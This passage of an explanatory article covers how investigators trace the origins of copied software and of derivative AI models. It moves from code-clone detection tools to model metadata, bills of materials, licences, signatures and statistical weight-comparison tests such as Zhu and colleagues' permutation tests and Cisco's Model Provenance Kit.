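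A threshold chosen for one kind of code may not suit another. *JC-Finder* (2025) adapted CENTRIS to Java, where developers often copy too little of a component to reach the threshold. The paper instead introduces a tool with no fixed threshold. Java programmers group their functions into classes, and the tool looks for a component's important classes.

These tools can also identify only the components in their databases. *Effective Construction of Feature Database of Fingerprinting Functions for Code-Clone SCA* (2026) points out that CENTRIS and two similar tools draw on about 12,000 projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of "likes". Real programs can borrow from many more, so tests limited to popular projects may overstate how well the tools work. A catalogue of well-known base models would have the same weakness if the fraud service ran on an obscure one.

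CENTRIS also estimates which version of a component somebody copied, giving most weight to functions that appear in few versions. It was right in 91.5% of 682 cases involving three widely reused components. Most of the errors came from programs that mixed functions from several versions. In later work, Choi and Woo object to assigning a single version to such code, since it can contain several. A merged model poses the same problem because it has several parent models.

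### Compiled programs and obfuscation

An investigator often has only the compiled program. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a particular kind of processor, discarding the comments and usually most of the names. It may also rearrange the code to make it run faster. The same source can therefore produce quite different instructions, depending on the processor and the compiler's optimization settings.

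*DERED* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matches compiled programs by looking for patterns that survive these changes. It sorts every instruction into one of seven categories, such as arithmetic, moving data or comparing values. For each function, it builds a seven-by-seven table of how often one category of instruction follows another. A neural network compares the tables to find functions that probably came from the same source. The tool then checks whether the matching functions call similar functions, since a copied component usually keeps much of its internal structure.

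A match can still mislead when two programs contain the same third component, as happened with Ripple and ArangoDB. DERED tries to determine which program supplied the code. Code tends to be central to the component where it originated, with many connections to the functions that the component offers to other programs, and is usually more peripheral in a program that borrowed it. DERED measures the code's centrality and its connections to these functions in each program, then uses both to classify the match.

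The researchers tested this on lzbench and minizip, two programs that both include the compression library bzip2. BinaryAI, a commercial tool, scored the similarity of the shared code between 0.91 and 0.98 and wrongly reported that lzbench had a minizip security flaw. DERED scored the same code between 0.08 and 0.15 and correctly matched lzbench with bzip2, from which lzbench had inherited a different, real flaw.

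DERED's accuracy, measured by F1 score, depends on how the programs were compiled. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high.

| Difference between the two compiled programs | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Same processor type and optimization level | 97.7% |
| Different processor type | 92.9% |
| Different optimization level | 92.0% |
| Both different | 78.1% |

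Either change alone causes a drop of about five percentage points, but both together cause a drop of nearly twenty. About half the test pairs were cases of reuse. Such cases would be much rarer in a search through thousands of unrelated components, so a larger share of the reported matches would probably be false.

Obfuscation means changing a program so that it is harder for people and tools to analyse but still works as before. It may replace meaningful names or reorganise the code's structure. It isn't necessarily a sign of wrongdoing. R8, the current standard compiler for Android apps, obfuscates code by default and also deletes code that the apps don't use.

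In *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection*, Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested ten tools that detect components in Android apps. They identified each app's actual components from its published source code, then ran the tools on 946 compiled apps. The table gives results for four of the tools, including those with the highest and lowest F1 scores.

| Tool | Components searched | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
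|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibPecker | Shortlist | 83.2% | 47.1% | 60.2% |
| LibHunter | Shortlist | 39.1% | 81.8% | 52.9% |
| LibLOOM | Full database | 18.8% | 57.2% | 28.3% |
| Orlis | Full database | 14.7% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

Even the best score is far below the figures for CENTRIS and DERED. The shortlists always included the correct components, which made the task easier than a real investigation, but LibPecker still missed more than half of the components. Recall fell sharply for LibPecker and another tool, LibScout, when the compiler had removed more than half of the code.

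Gu and colleagues attribute the losses to obfuscation, shrinking and optimization together, and their results don't isolate the effect of obfuscation. They recommend that tools also examine images, settings and other files that compilers usually leave unchanged.

Several things could explain the gap between these scores and the earlier ones. CENTRIS works on source code, which is easier to match, and each study used different programs. Gu and colleagues also note that most developers of detection tools test them on data they assembled themselves, as the makers of CENTRIS and DERED did. A method for tracing models could also look more reliable in its developers' own tests than in independent ones.

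### From code to models

The four types of clone correspond roughly to the ways of making a derivative model.

| Clone type | Change to the code | Closest counterpart for models | What remains to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only layout or comments | Re-upload under a new name | Identical weights |
| 2 | New names, same structure | Quantization | The same weights at lower precision |
| 3 | Some code added, removed or edited | Fine-tuning, merging or pruning | Weights that are still similar |
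| 4 | Different code that does the same job | Distillation into a model with fresh weights | Behaviour |

The correspondence helps an investigator choose a method. If the fraud service runs on a re-uploaded model, comparing files may be enough. If someone fine-tuned the model to remove its safeguards, the investigator needs a measure of partial similarity. If the model is a student with fresh weights, the investigator can compare only behaviour. Similar behaviour is weak evidence because, as with type 4 clones, two developers could have arrived at it separately.

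Quantization resembles a type 2 clone only loosely, because rounding a weight permanently discards some of its precision, while renaming a variable does not affect how the program runs. An investigator can sometimes compensate by quantizing the suspected base model in the same way before comparing the two models, much as winnowing replaces all variable names before comparing code. To do this, the investigator must know or guess which rounding procedure the maker used.

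The larger difficulty is that weights are continuous numbers. Someone who edits a program usually leaves most lines unchanged, and winnowing depends on those unchanged stretches. Fine-tuning can shift almost every weight slightly. Suppose three neighbouring weights in the base model are 0.1234, −0.0871 and 0.0415, and after fine-tuning they are 0.1236, −0.0870 and 0.0412. None has moved by more than 0.0003, but their hashes no longer match. Schleimer and colleagues noted the same limit for images, sound and video, where, unlike in text and program code, two nearly identical copies can have completely different digital representations.

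Tracing a fine-tuned model requires a measure of distance or correlation, which makes coincidence harder to judge than it is with code. Two programs rarely share a 149-character stretch of code by accident, but a moderate correlation between two sets of weights means little without control models for comparison.

Cryptographic hashes don't solve the problem either. These are checksums designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same value. Two model files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. If the hashes differ, the files might hold unrelated models, the same model with one weight changed, or the same weights saved in another format. Code files have this problem too, but a tool can divide them into small pieces and find the ones nobody edited. For a model, that works only if some parts of the weights stayed exactly the same, for instance because the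 person fine-tuning it didn't change certain layers.

The underlying difference, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026), is that programs are symbolic artifacts and models are trained ones. People can read a program's instructions, and they can often rebuild it from source to check where it came from. Reading a model's weights does not reveal how the model will behave. Developers generally can't repeat a training run and get exactly the same weights, so a hash can't confirm that a checkpoint came from the training procedure its publisher describes.

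The order of the weights causes a further problem. Hidden units are the processing units between a model's input and its output, and their order within a layer is arbitrary. Take a tiny network with one input x and two hidden units. One unit multiplies x by 2 and the other multiplies it by 7. Each applies the same function f to the result, and the network then adds them with weights of 3 and 5:

y = 3f(2x) + 5f(7x)

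Swapping the two units gives

y = 5f(7x) + 3f(2x),

which is the same sum. But the stored weights have changed from (2, 7) and (3, 5) to (7, 2) and (5, 3), so a comparison position by position finds no agreement. More generally, if W₁ holds the weights going into the hidden units, W₂ holds the weights coming out, and P is a matrix that reorders the units, then

W₂ f(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x).

Ten hidden units can be in 3,628,800 different orders, and the layers of a large language model contain thousands of units.

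Moving whole functions around in a program causes much less trouble, because winnowing and CENTRIS can recognise a function wherever it appears. With models, an investigator has to match up their units before comparing weights, and Zhu and colleagues designed one of their tests to handle reordered units. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder units, so a simple comparison still works for most derivatives that haven't been disguised.

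CENTRIS's method of handling borrowed code applies better to models. Suppose the investigator suspects the fraud service runs on a particular fine-tune of a popular base model. The service's model would closely resemble that fine-tune even if it came from a different fine-tune of the same base, just as ArangoDB resembled Ripple because both contained RocksDB. The investigator could subtract the base model's weights from each of the two models and compare the remaining changes. If those are also similar, they are better evidence of a specific connection than the overall resemblance.

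The record-reading part of software composition analysis also has a counterpart for AI models. Most language models on Hugging Face come with a configuration file that lists features such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) compares this file to a package manifest, because the software that runs the model needs it to build the empty network before loading the weights. An error in the architecture settings can stop the model from loading, so uploaders have a reason to get them right. However, the model will run just as well if the uploader leaves out its parent model or names the wrong one.

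## Origins that developers declare

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can state which model they made it from, much as programmers list a component in a manifest. Programmers who leave out a component soon notice, because the package manager doesn't fetch it. Failing to list a base model is easier to overlook, because the derivative already contains what it inherited.

### The records that accompany a model

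Five kinds of record can contain information about a model's origin.

| Record | Contents | Possible clue to the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A description of the model in ordinary prose | An account of how the developer made it |
| Base-model tag | A structured entry in the model's metadata | The name of one or more parents, often with the kind of derivation |
| Configuration file | The settings that software needs to build the network | The name or folder of the checkpoint where training started |
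| Licence file | The full legal terms and copyright notices | The name of the original developer |
| AI bill of materials | A machine-readable list of models, datasets and software | An entry for the base model |

*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite, whose metadata lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, along with a Llama 3 licence and the training dataset. An investigator can quickly find the declared base model from a record like this.

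Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face specify a parent. The base-model tag is optional and nobody verifies it (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). Some models without a tag were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the share of derivatives with a missing tag is unknown. Measuring it would require finding the undeclared derivatives first.

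Model cards are more common but less precise. Laufer and colleagues found one for 67% of models, and derivatives tend to have shorter, more standardised cards than the models they came from. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analysed more than 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no card or a card with no useful information about their pretrained ancestor. The remaining cards often gave only the root of the family tree. From a manual check of 500 cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the direct parent, which would be at most about a fifth of all models.

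### How complete the bills of materials are

An AI bill of materials is meant to gather this scattered information in one standard format. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tested how much of it the repositories could supply. The study took a snapshot of 2,942,466 public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. It produced a bill for each one with a tool from OWASP, a software security organisation. The tool collects whatever it can find in the repository and scores the bill out of 100.

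The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7. These scores are somewhat inflated because a fifth of the available points are for structural fields, such as the serial number, which the tool fills in for every model. On average, the bills received less than a fifth of the 30 points available in the model-card category.

| Field | Share of bills containing it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
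| Description of any kind | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Almost every bill had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The tool may have caused some of the gaps. Intended use is a standard part of a model card, so its absence from all 97,940 bills suggests that the tool failed to extract it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear.

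They list the base model among the things users need to know but did not measure that field, so a bill could score well without identifying the base model. However, many of the 269 top-scoring models were quantized or redistributed versions of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen, so derivatives are not always the worst documented.

### Filling in missing records

If publishers leave fields blank, software can sometimes infer the contents. Ajibode and colleagues built a tool that predicts missing metadata from a model's tags and from the names of the settings in its configuration file. They studied 317,133 language models and found that a derivative keeps, on average, 98% of its parent's setting names. The few that change can reveal how somebody modified the model. A quantized model, for example, often gains a setting for the number of bits per weight.

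The tool predicts a model's task, licence, architecture, training library and reuse method (the operation that produced it, such as fine-tuning or merging), but not its parent. The researchers took the parent from the configuration file or the base-model tag. For instance, the configuration file of a model called rockchatbot contains the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small. The researchers found such an entry for 93% of the models, but some entries were only temporary folders on the uploader's computer. After discarding entries they couldn't match to a model in their collection, they had 150,951 parent-child pairs.

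More than half of the models, 167,089, had no identifiable reuse method, so the researchers used their tool to predict one. They then followed each family from its root to its last descendants and recorded the sequence of operations, counting consecutive repeats of the same operation as one.

| | Declared metadata only | With predicted reuse methods |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of descent | 31,795 | 131,788 |
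| Distinct patterns of reuse | 76 | 155 |
| Chains consisting only of fine-tuning | 39.1% | 56.6% |

The second column includes 86 patterns that were absent from the declared metadata, such as fine-tuning followed by an adapter. Seven of the original patterns disappeared because they turned out to be parts of longer ones.

These 86 patterns are sequences of operations, not newly discovered parent models. Their number is uncertain because the tool predicted the reuse method correctly 83% of the time in a test on 16,579 models, and a single wrong prediction can create a pattern that no real model followed. The test's reference answers came largely from keywords in names, tags and configuration files, which can also be wrong. The finding that publishers under-report fine-tuning is better supported because it is based on tens of thousands of models. But the label "fine-tuning" doesn't distinguish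 between teaching a model medical vocabulary and training it to stop refusing requests.

Predicted licences need even more caution. The tool was correct about 74% of the time, and even a correct guess at a missing licence label doesn't give anyone permission to use the model.

Similar metadata does not establish that one model was derived from another. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same model tend to have more similar metadata than a parent and its child, so an investigator who looked only for the closest match could mistake a sibling for the parent.

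### Following declared chains

Declared origins are most useful when somebody finds a fault in one model and needs to know which others to check. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used base-model tags to trace the relatives of 16,977 models that a security database had flagged. The database flags security flaws, not missing safeguards. One common flaw is code hidden in the model file that runs when somebody loads the model.

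Developers declared a parent for 3,765 of the flagged models. Only 136 of the flagged models had declared children, 419 in total, and 43 of those children were also flagged. The true number of children may be higher, because the search could not find derivatives without a tag.

The 43 do not show how often flaws pass from parent models to their derivatives. One flagged text classifier had 24 declared derivatives, most of them unscanned. Four had been converted to a safer file format, which can remove this kind of flaw even though the weights still come from the flagged model. The tags therefore identify models to examine, each of which needs its own test.

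### Licences that disappear

A licence can also indicate a model's origin. If an application comes with the Llama licence, it probably contains a Llama model or something made from one. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often developers keep a model's licence terms when they build it into an application. They searched GitHub for Python programs that load popular Hugging Face models, then compared each program's licence with the model's.

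By their rules, 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5%) violated the model's licence. In 85% of these cases, the model had an AI-specific licence and the application had a permissive one, which allows almost any use as long as the user preserves the required notices. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences led to an application that also had one.

The violation rate depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licences conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues checked the same links against the European Union's compatibility table, the rate fell from 35.5% to 3.2%, and with a table from an earlier study it fell to 1.1%. They argue that their own table is more accurate because it includes AI-specific licences. Some developers may also have meant the permissive licence to cover only their own code, not the model. The 35.5% is therefore a sign of widespread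 neglect rather than a count of proven breaches. Even where no licence was breached, an investigator who reads only the application's licence will often find no sign of the model's licence.

Even permissive licences usually require people to pass on the licence text and copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with such licences and found the full text in only 4.2% of them, and both the text and a copyright notice in only 3.2%. Among applications using models that had both, only 5.75% kept the notice. A missing notice is poor evidence of concealment because nearly everybody omits it.

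### What a digital signature proves

A publisher can sign a model file so that others can detect changes to it. The publisher's software computes a cryptographic hash of the file and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The publisher also releases a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature against their own copy of the file. The check fails if even one bit of the file has changed.

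A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed the file's exact bytes. If reliable evidence links the key to a company, the signature also shows that the company published the file. This helps an investigator who needs a genuine copy of a base model for comparison.

A valid signature does not show where a model's weights came from. Somebody could download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and sign the result with their own key, and the new signature would be valid. The original developer's signature wouldn't match the altered file, but, as with any mismatched hash, that would not reveal that the file was derived from the developer's model.

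A signature on a bill of materials has the same limit. It identifies who made a statement about the model's origin, but the statement may be false. Evidence recorded during training would be stronger. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that produces a signed bill during training, with hashes and details of the datasets and computing environment. If a trustworthy system also recorded the hash of the starting checkpoint, it could document a real link between parent and child, but the person training the model would have to agree to use it.

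Signatures also help only if people check them. Nguyen and colleagues analysed code from 817 software projects that referred to flagged models. None of the recurring patterns they found included a check of the model's provenance.

### When the publisher does not cooperate

Suppose the person who made the fraud service's model also published it on Hugging Face. They could leave the base-model tag blank, name an unrelated model, or name a distant ancestor and omit the steps in between. They could also edit the configuration file.

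A blank tag is weak evidence of its publisher's motives. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 derivatives, 100 have publishers with something to hide. If all 100 leave the tag blank and half of the other 9,900 do so out of carelessness, only about 2% of the 5,050 blank tags conceal anything. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore designed their tracing tool to report an inconsistency only when a publisher makes an explicit claim that the weights contradict with high confidence, never because a tag is missing.

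A false tag is more revealing once detected, though it may still be an honest mistake. Detecting it requires evidence from the model itself. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Llama3-V, a 2024 project that outsiders showed to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. No routine check caught the copying, and it was found only because people with the right skills chose to investigate.

Declarations are still worth collecting, because most people who modify models have no reason to hide the source, and naming a popular base model can attract users. Some publishers of models without safeguards probably name the base for the same reason, while others don't name it. A platform can find the declared derivatives of a banned model with a simple search and use the more demanding technical tests only on the rest.

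Those technical tests also depend on declarations, because researchers need models of known parentage to check whether a test works. Bin Adil and Aamir assembled 15 such models for their benchmark. They confirmed each model's parent from technical reports, release notes and other documentation by the organisations involved, instead of relying on the base-model tag. If a tag had named a model's grandparent, a test that correctly identified the parent would have been marked wrong.

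Better documentation also doesn't remove the bias toward publishers who were open about their work. They released most of the models with well-documented parents, so a test could identify all of those models correctly and still fail on one that somebody had deliberately disguised.

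## Comparing the weights of two models

If the police have seized the fraud service's server, the investigator can compare the model's weights with those of known models instead of relying on what the operator declared. Simple comparisons fail in several ways, so researchers have developed statistical tests and scoring tools.

### Why weights carry ancestry

A common measure of agreement between two sets of weights is cosine similarity. It treats each set as a long list of numbers, multiplies the lists position by position, adds the products and divides by the lengths of both lists:

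cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 if one list is a scaled copy of the other, and close to 0 if the lists are unrelated. Two lists of n random numbers typically have a similarity within about 1/√n of zero, because the positive and negative products nearly cancel. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid contains 16,777,216 weights, so two separately drawn random grids typically have a similarity within about 1/4,096, or 0.0002, of zero.

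Fine-tuning changes a base model's weights from W to W + Δ. Let r be the length of Δ divided by the length of W. If Δ points in no particular direction relative to W, the similarity between the two models is

cos(W, W + Δ) = 1/√(1 + r²).

A change a tenth as large as the original weights gives a similarity of 0.995. A change as large as the original weights gives 0.71, and one ten times as large gives 0.10, which is about 400 times the typical value for random grids. Fine-tuning normally makes small changes, so a derivative stays very close to its parent by this measure.

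Pretraining moves the weights much further, but it doesn't make the weights from separate runs more alike. For example, two models might each develop a hidden unit that responds to dates, but it could be unit 7 in one and unit 3,012 in the other, depending on which unit's random starting weights happened to suit the task. Nothing in later training pushes the two units toward the same position. A fine-tune of the first model, however, inherits the unit in position 7.

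Some weights are less useful for telling whether two models are related. Normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through a model, usually start with every weight set to 1. If these weights stay positive, they can have a high cosine similarity even in unrelated models. Trained weights also have patterns that random numbers lack. An investigator therefore can't rely on the formula for random grids, and needs to know how similar the weights of unrelated trained models are.

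### A test of independence

Zhu and colleagues found a way to get that baseline from the known model itself, without any control models. Their null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to disprove, is that the two finished models are independent:

H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂

The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a match at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.01 means that one in a hundred unrelated pairs would match at least this well by chance. The probability that the models are related also depends on how likely the relationship was before the test, so a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that this probability is 99%.

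The method relies on the order of hidden units being arbitrary. When a developer draws random starting weights, every order of the units is equally likely. The usual training algorithms also treat all units alike, so reordering the units before training gives the same result as reordering them afterwards. Training is therefore just as likely to produce a reordered copy of the finished model as the model itself. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable.

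If the suspect model is unrelated to the known model, it should match the known model's actual order no better than it matches a shuffled one. An investigator can make T shuffled copies and count how many match the suspect at least as well as the original does. If that number is k, the p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(T + 1).

With 99 shuffled copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/100. Zhu and colleagues used this version of the test and measured similarity by the distance between the two models' weights. Earlier researchers had rejected distance as a guide to ancestry because related models are sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that comparison with shuffled copies corrects for this by putting different pairs of models on a common scale.

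Getting a p-value of one in a billion this way would take about a billion shuffles. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a faster version. It finds the unit in the suspect model that most resembles each unit in the known model, then checks whether the matching units are in the same positions.

For example, take a layer with five hidden units, each with two incoming weights:

| Position | Known model | Fine-tune of it | Unrelated model |
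|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2) | (−0.7, 0.4) |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.8) | (−0.2, −0.8) |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.5) | (−0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.3) |
| 4 | (−0.4, −0.7) | (−0.5, −0.7) | (0.7, −0.5) |
| 5 | (0.5, −0.6) | (0.6, −0.6) | (−0.1, 0.7) |

The method calculates the cosine similarity between every unit in one model and every unit in the other. The fine-tune's unit 1 has a similarity of 0.99 with the known model's unit 1 but only 0.38 with the known model's unit 2. An algorithm then pairs the units one to one to maximize the total similarity. The known model's units 1 to 5 pair with units 1 to 5 of the fine-tune, in that order, and with units 3, 5, 1, 2 and 4 of the unrelated model.

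The unrelated model's pairs are also quite similar, with cosines between 0.94 and 0.98, because the algorithm picked the best available partners. The test therefore disregards how similar the pairs are and considers only their order. It measures agreement with the Spearman rank correlation,

r = 1 − 6Σd²/(h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position in the known model and its partner's position in the suspect. For the fine-tune, every d is 0 and r is 1. For the unrelated model, the differences are −2, −3, 2, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 22, so r = 1 − 132/120 = −0.1.

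Five units can be ordered in 120 ways. Only one order agrees perfectly, so the fine-tune's p-value is 1/120, or 0.008. Of the 120 orders, 73 have a correlation of −0.1 or higher, so the unrelated model's p-value is 0.61. Real layers have thousands of units, too many to list every order, so Zhu and colleagues use a standard approximation to convert the correlation into a p-value.

The last step combines the layers. Because one layer's units can be in any order regardless of the order in the others, each layer provides a separate test when the models are independent. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the L layers' p-values,

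X = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L),

and compares X with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom, which is the distribution it would follow if the null hypothesis were true. If two layers each had a p-value of 1/120, X would be 19.1 and the combined p-value 0.0007. A model with 32 layers of thousands of units can produce far smaller values.

The p-value is exact only if training treated all units alike. Giving units different learning rates according to their positions would break this condition. Only one of the two models has to meet it, so a developer who knows how its own model was trained can rely on a low p-value without knowing how the suspect model was made. A high p-value is less informative, because somebody may have reordered the suspect model's units after fine-tuning.

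### How well the test separates models

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, including six trained from scratch and various fine-tunes of them. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related and 141 were not, according to public documentation.

One form of the matching test compares the units' incoming weights, and the other compares the units' activations, the values they produce when both models process the same text. The table shows some of the results for comparisons with Llama 2 7B.

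| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | p-value from weights | p-value from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | No | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 7B 1.1 | No | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 7B 1.5 | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
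| Orca 2 7B | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Models that share a name can have different base models. Vicuna 1.1 is a fine-tune of the original Llama, while Vicuna 1.5 is a fine-tune of Llama 2, and the test clearly separates them. The original Llama and Llama 2 count as independent even though Meta made both.

All 69 related pairs had p-values this low in both forms of the test. This was true even for Llemma, which had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The p-values of the unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

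Because the p-values of unrelated pairs are evenly spread, a cut-off of 0.01 should produce one or two false alarms among 141 unrelated pairs. The gap between related and unrelated pairs is wide enough to allow a much stricter cut-off. A cut-off of one in a billion would still have caught every related pair in this experiment, and a platform that used it to compare one upload with two million unrelated models should expect about 0.002 false alarms.

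A p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁷ accounts only for coincidence in the order of the units. The chance of a mistake is vastly greater, because somebody may have copied the wrong file or mislabelled a model.

The method also worked on larger models. When Zhu and colleagues compared the leaked Miqu-70B with Llama 2 70B, the p-value was again below 10⁻³⁰⁷. For two other models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, the p-values were 0.57 and 0.54.

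Zhu and colleagues also measured how much the models' next-token predictions differed, but this was a poor guide to ancestry. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, yet its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than did those of the original Llama and Amber, neither of which descends from Llama 2. Code Llama's makers had trained it further on program code, which presumably changed its predictions but left most of the inherited order of its units intact.

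### A second test for reordered units

The first test fails if somebody reorders the suspect's hidden units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Suppose the maker of the fine-tune in the five-unit example reorders its units so that the known model's units 1 to 5 pair with positions 4, 1, 5, 3 and 2. The squared differences add up to 24, r falls to −0.2 and the p-value rises to 0.66, so the fine-tune looks unrelated to the known model.

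Zhu and colleagues' second test takes advantage of the design of most current language models, in which each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and the up projection. For an input x, the unit calculates

σ(g·x) × (u·x),

where g is its gate weights, u is its up-projection weights and σ is a fixed function. Because the unit multiplies the two results together, anyone who moves its gate weights to a new position must move its up-projection weights there too, or the model's answers will change.

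The second test therefore pairs the units twice, once by the values from their gates and once by the values from their up projections, and calculates the Spearman correlation between the two sets of pairs. In the rearranged fine-tune, both pairings give 4, 1, 5, 3 and 2, so r is 1 even though this differs from the original order. In an unrelated model, a unit's gate and up projection would usually match best with different units.

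This test doesn't have the first test's mathematical guarantee, because two models trained separately might develop some similar units, and both halves of those units could then match. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested it experimentally. The results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and the result for every related pair was too small for the computer to represent. The result behaves like a p-value in practice, but 141 pairs are too few to show whether a value of one in a million occurs once in a million unrelated pairs.

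Two models trained on the same data by the same procedure would be most likely to produce a false match. Zhu and colleagues trained such a pair using the architecture of OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data.

| Training tokens | First test, weights | First test, activations | Second test |
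|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.641 | 0.119 | 0.809 |
| 1 billion | 0.789 | 0.483 | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.343 |
| 18 billion | 0.819 | 0.141 | 0.027 |

Zhu and colleagues report no false positives, but that depends on the cut-off, since the last value, 0.027, would count as a match at the common threshold of 0.05. One such value among 12 isn't surprising, and it is far from those of the related pairs. However, it comes from the longest run, which used 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used to train Llama 2. A longer experiment would show more convincingly that the two models don't drift towards a match.

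The second test can also compare models with different architectures. If a model's units have no gates, Zhu and colleagues train a small gated layer to imitate one of the model's layers, then run the test on the imitation. This gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes, but 0.36 for GPT-2 and OpenAI's earlier GPT model, which are unrelated.

Other researchers had already tried to get around reordering. HuRef, a method by Zeng and colleagues, compares products of certain weight matrices instead of the matrices themselves. If P is a matrix that reorders units, multiplying two neighbouring matrices cancels it out:

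(W₂Pᵀ)(PW₁) = W₂W₁

HuRef gives a similarity score but no p-value, and Zhu and colleagues found other ways to change the weights that defeat HuRef but not their second test. REEF, by Zhang and colleagues, compares two models' internal activations on the same inputs, using a measure that reordering doesn't affect. REEF also produces a score, so an investigator using either method needs control models to judge what counts as high.

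### Finding which layers a model inherited

The second test works on one layer at a time, so an investigator can also compare every layer of one model with every layer of another.

Zhu and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Llama 3.2 3B, a 28-layer model that Meta made by pruning the 8B model. This gave them 896 pairs of layers to test. They counted a pair as a match if the result was below 0.0001, a threshold that should produce about 0.09 matches by chance if the results behave like p-values. The matches indicated which layer of the larger model Meta had probably kept for each layer of the smaller one.

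Pruning had reduced each layer from 14,336 hidden units to 8,192. Pairing individual units showed that those kept in the first layer came from across the original range, not just the first 8,192 positions. Pruned models from other developers, including NVIDIA's Minitron, also had matching layers.

The choice of which part to compare matters when a model shares some layers with another, as StripedHyena-Nous-7B does with Mistral 7B, the source of those layers. Zhu and colleagues applied the matching method to separate sets of weights in the two models' input layers and first main layers.

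| Set of weights | Result |
|---|---|
| Embedding (turns tokens into lists of numbers) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Attention query | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |
| Attention key | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attention value | 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ |
| Attention output | 0.010 |
| Gate | 0.517 |
| Up projection | 0.716 |
| Down projection (weights leaving the hidden units) | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |

The attention weights control how the model relates tokens to one another. An investigator who tested only the up projection, which the first test normally uses, would have found no connection in this layer. The attention output's p-value of 0.010 is ambiguous, since at least one of eight independent tests would produce a value that low by chance about 8% of the time. These sets of weights aren't independent, so Zhu and colleagues did not combine the results with Fisher's method.

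### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

The independence tests require a known model to compare with the suspect model. The investigator of the fraud service may not know which models to test, and running a detailed test against thousands of possible parents could take a long time.

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, released in 2026, has a scan mode that looks for a model's likely base by comparing it with stored fingerprints of about 150 base models. These come from more than 45 families and 20 publishers, and range from 135 million to over 70 billion parameters. Another mode compares two chosen models. The tool runs on an ordinary processor.

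It calculates five signals from the weights:

| Signal | What the tool compares | Cisco's reason for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How the tokens' embeddings are arranged relative to one another | The arrangement is specific to a training run and survives fine-tuning |
| Embedding norm distribution | The lengths of the embeddings | They reflect how often the model saw each token |
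| Norm layer fingerprint | The weights of the normalization layers | They change little during fine-tuning |
| Layer energy profile | How the size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last | Separate training runs produce different profiles |
| Weight-value cosine | A sample of weights in corresponding layers | Separately trained models should have a similarity near zero |

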